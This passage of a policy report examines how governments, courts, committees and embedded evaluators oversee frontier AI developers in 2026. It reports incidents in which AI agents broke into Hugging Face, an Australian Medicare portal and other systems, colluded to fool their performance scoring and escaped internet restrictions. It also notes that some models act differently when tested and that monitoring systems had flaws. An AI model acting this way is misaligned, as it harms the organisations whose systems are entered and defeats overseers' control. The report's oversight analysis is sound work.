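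The changes also covered less than the announcements suggested. Reuters reporters who tried the Grok chatbot afterwards found that it still made sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when they told it that the person hadn't agreed. Fewer of the images were appearing publicly on X, however, which mattered to the victims because strangers had been posting them in replies for everyone to see. A regulator who had restored access based only on a letter from the company would have missed that the chatbot was still making the images, which an afternoon of testing would have shown.

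### The Pentagon's sanction against safety limits

In the cases of Fable 5, ChatGPT and Grok, governments wanted a company to do more to prevent harm. But in early 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of the defense market because the company would not remove two limits on how customers could use its models.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain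 risk on 3 March. The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

The Pentagon's position is that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. If a model refused to cooperate mid-operation, soldiers might die. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to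 the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

This is a good argument for buying from somebody else, but Anthropic complained that the government had gone far beyond changing suppliers. The first announcement banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin's March decision, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, records Anthropic's position that Claude isn't ready for safe use in either of the two areas. Anthropic also maintains that the government punished it for saying so in public.

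Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California (27 August 2026) | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. (25 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
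| Was the lack of a prior hearing lawful? | No | Yes, because of urgency |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the record justifying the government's actions "is slim". She found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if asked.

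The appeals court interpreted a law about the risk that any person might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law also required malice. The ruling covers Pentagon work and doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

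The majority's reading is very broad. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so any of them could count as a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon disliked the refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether the same reasoning would apply to a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection.

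On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it sees no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

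As far as is publicly known, the sanction has not made Anthropic drop either limit. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has accepted similar limits from OpenAI, which says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' terms may differ in ways that matter to the military, such as who decides whether an operation breaks them. But the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI makes it hard to argue that no supplier with such limits can be trusted.

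### Why speed costs predictability

The Commerce Department could act within days because it didn't have to publish a threshold, prove its case or hear from Anthropic first. Each of those steps would have helped developers predict what might get a model banned. The European Commission has to take more of these steps before it can withdraw a model.

Officials with this much discretion can also pull a company in opposite directions, so that satisfying one department may offend another. In June the Commerce Department held back Anthropic's models until they refused more requests. At the time, the Pentagon was removing the same company's models from its systems because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use them for everything it wanted. In early September, after the California ruling and a day after Lutnick commented on the company, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael publicly insisted that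 Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

A company in this position may conclude that it needs good relations with officials more than it needs good safeguards. Amodei took a hands-off role in the June talks, which reportedly reduced friction, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. That may have been sensible, but who negotiates for a company has no bearing on whether its model is safe. Developers may also become warier of outside researchers. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, so the next company to hear of a bypass may want the finder to tell nobody else.

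Courts can correct a mistake, but slowly. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. By the time they ruled in September, the 180-day period for removing Claude had passed.

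The government could make its emergency powers more predictable without losing much speed. It could give the company written reasons on the day of the order, publish the level of danger that justifies an order, and let the order expire unless officials defend it at a hearing, as in the proposal for a 72-hour emergency order. But the government would lose some leverage. Part of the pressure on Anthropic in June came from not knowing what would satisfy the government or how long the shutdown would last, and a company that knows when an order will expire can decide to wait.

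## What difference does a formal seat make?

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after the model's release. A formal governance role can let an outsider step in earlier, before a release or even during training. OpenAI has a committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, and in October 2025 two American states made OpenAI promise to keep it. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been arranging for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Developers also have seats in the bodies that write their rules, which gives regulators knowledge they lack but also gives companies a chance to weaken the rules.

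### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. By 2024 it wanted a structure that would make raising money easier. State attorneys general oversee American nonprofits, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, in this case everyone. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from Delaware and California, the company proposed that the nonprofit control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose.

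The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose this plan in return for a list of commitments. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these provisions about the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and the company's board:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the company.
- It can demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even for a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
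- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same regular information as the directors.
- When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.

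California also secured rights for itself. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, the loss of its power to appoint the company's directors, or a move out of California. The state can hire experts to examine such a plan at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available for a meeting every quarter.

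These rights mostly give the state notice when someone wants to change who controls OpenAI. They don't specifically require the company to report that the committee has blocked a model or that agents have escaped from a test. The attorney general has three weeks to object or go to court, but he can't veto anything by himself.

The extent of the committee's own power is unclear. The agreement mentions halting a release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could probably have demanded better containment. The contract that defines its approval right would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

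### Has the committee used its power?

In an interview soon after the agreements, the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

He said more in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that the committee's requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted.

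A delayed release is a safety change, so the committee seems to have made a difference. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether the company fixed anything in the meantime. The states can't take much credit for the delays, because the committee could already delay releases before they got involved. Their achievement was stopping OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight.

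The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June and advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. The committee could have demanded a pause if it knew about this, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it knew. The company says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

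The committee's role in the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September is just as unclear. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The committee may have insisted on withholding the model, or it may only have agreed with the staff.

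The committee may also be poorly equipped and not very independent. Its four members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it has its own staff. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October 2026 but hadn't named anyone by September. The two directors it had added that summer sat on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

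A committee that holds back an important model may also be making its own organisation poorer. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That stake was worth $130 billion at the time and nearly $200 billion a year later. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the company. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that, but the company didn't resist either of the two delays, so they don't show what would happen if it did.

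Outsiders can check very little about whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them and could confirm from public information that the company was keeping five. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mainly because nothing suggested otherwise.

### Can the states enforce the agreements?

Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. But it sets no fines. If OpenAI gave the committee too few staff, California would have to persuade a judge that this broke a promise to provide "reasonable" resources, and then ask for an order to provide more. A threat to undo the restructuring isn't very credible, because doing so would be so disruptive.

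The states had more leverage before the deal, when OpenAI needed their consent. A regulator with that leverage should ask for everything it will need later, including reports on the committee's decisions, because it may not get another chance.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its company over the Hugging Face break-in, under unfair competition and public nuisance law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem every major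 developer has found, and that it has already strengthened its safeguards, but no court has ruled yet.

The lawsuit suggests that California didn't learn enough from its right to regular meetings. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A duty to report such incidents to the state as they happened would have been more useful than a quarterly meeting whose agenda OpenAI helps set.

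### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Unlike a tester who gets a model just before release, an embedded evaluator can see what the model did earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the danger a model poses also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, which a test of the finished model doesn't assess. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

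On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both talked of giving them access like an employee's. The companies then had to work out what that meant, and both at first wanted significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

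Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. In October it announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks these are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI show the difference:

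| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models try to subvert their developer |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team as colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can propose others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, and some sensitive material within them |
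| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The restrictions on talking to staff could matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with concerns may not want to share them on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

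Staff may already be nervous. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but evaluators will learn less from employees who believe Balesni's account.

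Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker positions than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose far more than an evaluation fee by embarrassing Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a developer should hold this role.

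It is early to judge results, because Apollo's four months can't end before March 2027. The best evidence so far comes from a short trial at OpenAI that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If the fixes work, the evaluators improved safety without having the power to order changes.

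### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The inspectors are NRC employees who work full-time at the plant. They can walk around without an escort, read fault records and sit in on daily meetings. The NRC limits how long they can stay at one plant so that they don't become too friendly with its staff. They usually can't shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown.

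The safety record of American plants improved greatly over the following decades. Training, equipment and the industry's own inspections also improved, so it is hard to say how much the residents contributed.

On-site inspectors don't catch everything. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors at the plant had seen signs of the leak but hadn't understood how serious it was. In late 2001, the agency had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but then let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the owner had influenced that decision.

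The largest American banks have similar teams from two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its own evaluators to these examiners but admits the comparison isn't perfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while METR has six people to read everything a frontier developer produces. A bank also can't choose its examiners or remove them.

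There is decent evidence that this kind of supervision reduces risk. The Federal Reserve pays extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank near the top in one district may get more attention than a bank of similar size that ranks much lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this difference to compare such banks. Those that got more attention had less risky loans, and they grew as fast and earned as much as the others.

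But examiners can miss things even when they work in the building. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, and its examiners learned from press reports how large the positions were. Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review blamed them for not forcing the bank to act on their warnings. The review counted 31 open warnings, about three times as many as at similar banks.

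Examiners who spend years at one bank may also start to adopt its point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

ARI nevertheless wants a standing federal team to supervise AI developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. This makes sense for a few very complicated companies that change quickly. The JPMorgan case suggests that the team would need direct access to developers' logs as well as their managers, and the Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that it would need deadlines after which a warning becomes an order.

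### Monitors and golden shares

A judge can put a monitor inside a company that has broken the law. In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and it appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to check the company's antitrust training and compliance. Apple, which had to pay him, objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview its executives, and tried unsuccessfully to have him removed. Two years later the Justice Department complained that Apple had never fully cooperated, but agreed to end the arrangement because Apple's compliance programme had improved so much.

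Apple would have dropped an ordinary consultant who annoyed it that much, but only the court could remove Bromwich. The public may still never see what a monitor finds. HSBC had a monitor for five years after the bank admitted failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, and in 2017 an appeals court allowed his report to stay secret. If California wins its case against OpenAI, the state could ask the judge to appoint a monitor.

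A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, however little of the company it owns. Britain kept golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, mainly to limit foreign control. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government got a golden share that gave it a say over matters such as closing plants. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois after the Commerce Secretary objected. The veto probably worked, although its purpose was to protect jobs rather than to improve safety.

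In 2021 an investor backed by the Chinese state took 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in Weibo and in parts of Alibaba. A director sees internal information and can object before a decision, which a regulator outside the company can't easily do. But the Chinese government could already suspend an app or block a share sale, so it is hard to tell what the seats add. The seats also seem to be mainly for controlling what people can read and watch. Any country that wanted a similar seat in an AI developer would have to consider how else a future government might use it.

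Ordinary shares would be a poor substitute for a formal seat. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the American government 5% of their equity, according to Not For Private Gain. A 5% stake without special rights wouldn't let the government stop anything. It would also make the government lose money whenever one of its agencies delayed a model.

### Developers who help write the rules

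The EU's Code of Practice is the best example of a seat for developers. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the drafting in September 2024. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the text and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Model providers had no vote, but they got separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them more of the drafters' time than most participants had.

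The EU had good reasons to involve developers in drafting the Code. Few people outside the companies knew how to test a frontier model or how long a test takes, and the Code's safety chapter builds on the safety frameworks they had already written. A company may also find it harder to attack a text it helped to shape. Meta still refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

Some of the text did get weaker. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that providers might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this was dangerous and undemocratic. The final version always requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;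 and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for additional risks, but they have more freedom to dismiss them.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed the companies' privileged access. That is plausible, but the workshops weren't the only influence. The American government was also attacking European technology rules, and there was a respectable legal argument that a voluntary code shouldn't add duties to the Act. The chairs kept a requirement for outside evaluation that some companies disliked, though they allowed exceptions. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the final Code was still too burdensome, which suggests that the companies hadn't captured the process.

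Since then, the AI Office has chaired the Signatory Taskforce, where the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it. The AI Office can explain its expectations to all of them at once and hear early about measures that don't work. But the Code contains many words such as "appropriate", and discussions with the companies could gradually settle what those words mean. The Taskforce also gives the companies a regular occasion for the joint bargaining that Scholz warned about.

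Standards bodies carry a similar risk but get less attention. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The work takes years of meetings, and a large company can more easily pay staff to attend them than a charity can. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half the members of their main AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

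To remedy this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group the same information and the same place in negotiations as the industry, so that the group would witness any concession a regulator might otherwise make in private. For the Taskforce, that might mean admitting a few independent safety researchers under a duty of confidentiality. The companies would probably speak less freely, which is a real drawback if the AI Office depends on their candour.

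### What makes a seat matter?

Five features seem to explain most of the differences between these seats: access to information, independent appointment and pay, a vote or veto, a duty to report to outsiders, and protection from removal.

The best evidence on independence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers changed the system for a random group of plants, which no longer chose their own auditors. The auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. ARI's plan borrows part of this idea. If the government certifies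 that there are enough good private verifiers, each developer would eventually choose one for each area of risk, and the government would assign another.

The table scores each seat from 0 (lacks the feature) to 2 (fully has it). The scores are rough judgements of each seat's formal terms and do not measure how well the people who hold the seats do their jobs.

| Seat | Information | Independent appointment and pay | Vote or veto | Duty to report outside | Protection from removal | Total |
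|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspectors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Bank examination team | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Chinese state's director at ByteDance's subsidiary | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| American golden share in U.S. Steel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Court-appointed monitor at Apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
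| METR at Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Developer in the Signatory Taskforce | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Developer in the drafting of the Code | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the last two rows, the developer holds the seat and chooses its own representative. A low total is reassuring there, because a developer with a vote and a permanent seat would be regulating itself.

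The inspectors and examiners get 1 for a veto because their agencies can stop a plant or a bank from operating, but an inspector or examiner generally can't do so alone. Oversight of Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank failed partly because inspectors and examiners depended on others to act. A high score therefore doesn't help much if the people who receive the reports are reluctant to act on them.

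OpenAI's committee and METR's team have the same total but opposite strengths. The committee can stop a release, but it seems to have no staff to investigate, and it doesn't have to tell anyone outside what it decides. METR can look almost anywhere at Anthropic and publish what it finds, but it can't stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. OpenAI could fix part of the committee's problem with a small change, by having its embedded evaluators report directly to the committee. The four part-time members would then hear about a warning like the one on 27 June from someone who doesn't work for the managers they oversee.

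Protection from removal is harder for a company to provide by itself, because it can usually withdraw that protection later. A law can require a company to have an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028, but a developer can still avoid strict scrutiny if it is free to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. It would help if the company had to give the regulator its reasons before ending the auditor's contract, and if the auditor could respond to them.

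## How do the tools work in combination?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced nearly all of these tools at once. Their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training and testing. Over the next four months, the European Commission, the US Senate and the Australian parliament questioned one or both companies, California sued OpenAI, and both companies signed the White House Accord. Both also made expensive changes to how they trained and tested models, but the largest changes in August came before any known official demand for them.

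### The incidents and what followed

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it, according to its technical report. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Later reviews found more cases, including OpenAI agents on Australian government websites and the visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent to the State Department.

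| Date (2026) | What the companies changed or disclosed | What public bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the first break-ins | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act (23 July) |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that doesn't meet stricter controls | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August | |
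| 24 August | | AI Office probably sends its first requests for information |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports halting outside tests of hacking ability and pausing riskier training for several weeks | |
| 9–10 September | OpenAI tells an Australian agency about the Medicare breach | Senate inquiry into OpenAI begins |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses most work with its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Australia's prime minister reveals the breaches; White House Accord |
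| 6 October | OpenAI describes live monitoring and faster notification | Australian parliamentary hearing |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on several incidents | Super Intelligence Force demands incident reports |
| 6–16 November | OpenAI names its embedded evaluators | AI Office sends further questions; California sues OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | |

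The evidence for the August pauses comes mainly from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for completing tasks well. Outsiders had no good way to check how complete either company's pause was.

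### Which changes can officials take credit for?

OpenAI announced its August pause six days before the AI Office probably sent its first requests and three weeks before the Senate inquiry, so neither could have caused it. Two bills had been introduced in July, but neither was close to becoming law. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to rule out as a cause, because Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

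Fear of regulation may have mattered even without a demand. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Fable 5 less than two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and every developer knew the department could send another letter. Having just lost control of its agents, OpenAI had good reason to act before officials did.

But OpenAI also had reasons that had nothing to do with government. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) explains that the agents were working together to fool the system that scored their performance, and had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's. A developer can't learn much from a test that its agents are cheating on, and no company wants an intruder in its network. OpenAI also sells agents to businesses, which won't give them access to important systems if they might abandon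 their tasks and attack someone.

Fear of liability is another possible motive. Organisations whose systems the agents had entered could sue, and a company that kept training after it knew about the problem would look worse in court. Each of these motives was a reason to pause, so the public evidence can't separate their effects. OpenAI's own interest seems sufficient to explain the first pauses, though fear of another shutdown may have made them longer or more public.

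Fear of antitrust suits can also discourage caution, since developers that agree to slow down together risk being sued. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A legal duty on all developers to slow down would largely remove that risk.

The August pause didn't fix OpenAI's containment. The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, and on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much wider pause, which covered training, testing and any other use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the 20 September escape led to this pause, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. On either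 account, an escape explains the pause more simply than anything an official did in September.

The Senate inquiry had begun by then. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Sam Altman a letter asking for answers and documents by 1 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Hawley asked 16 questions and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after it had detected rogue behaviour "reckless". Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately urged OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they needed to judge its models' risks. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*.

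Hawley had asked for information, not a pause, so his inquiry deserves little credit for the changes of late September. It could still establish when OpenAI knew that the agents were misbehaving, which outside evaluators couldn't. METR and Redwood Research had sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, and they mostly examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Hawley also complained that they had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. A Senate committee can subpoena the managers' messages, and combining those with the evaluators' skilled reading of the agents' records would give a much better account of what went wrong. But Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue the inquiry.

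Anthropic's latest delay is the most surprising change in the timeline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data.) No official is known to have demanded the delay. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February, so a developer can evidently withdraw a promise and later do something similar. The delay may have been a response to the incidents, or a way to show lawmakers that slowing down was possible. Amodei described it in a post that also proposed legislation.

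### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

On 18 June an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face break-in. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address.

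OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records, but the delay was serious because the government had no other reliable way of finding out about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why OpenAI hadn't gone directly to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him admitting that this wasn't good enough.

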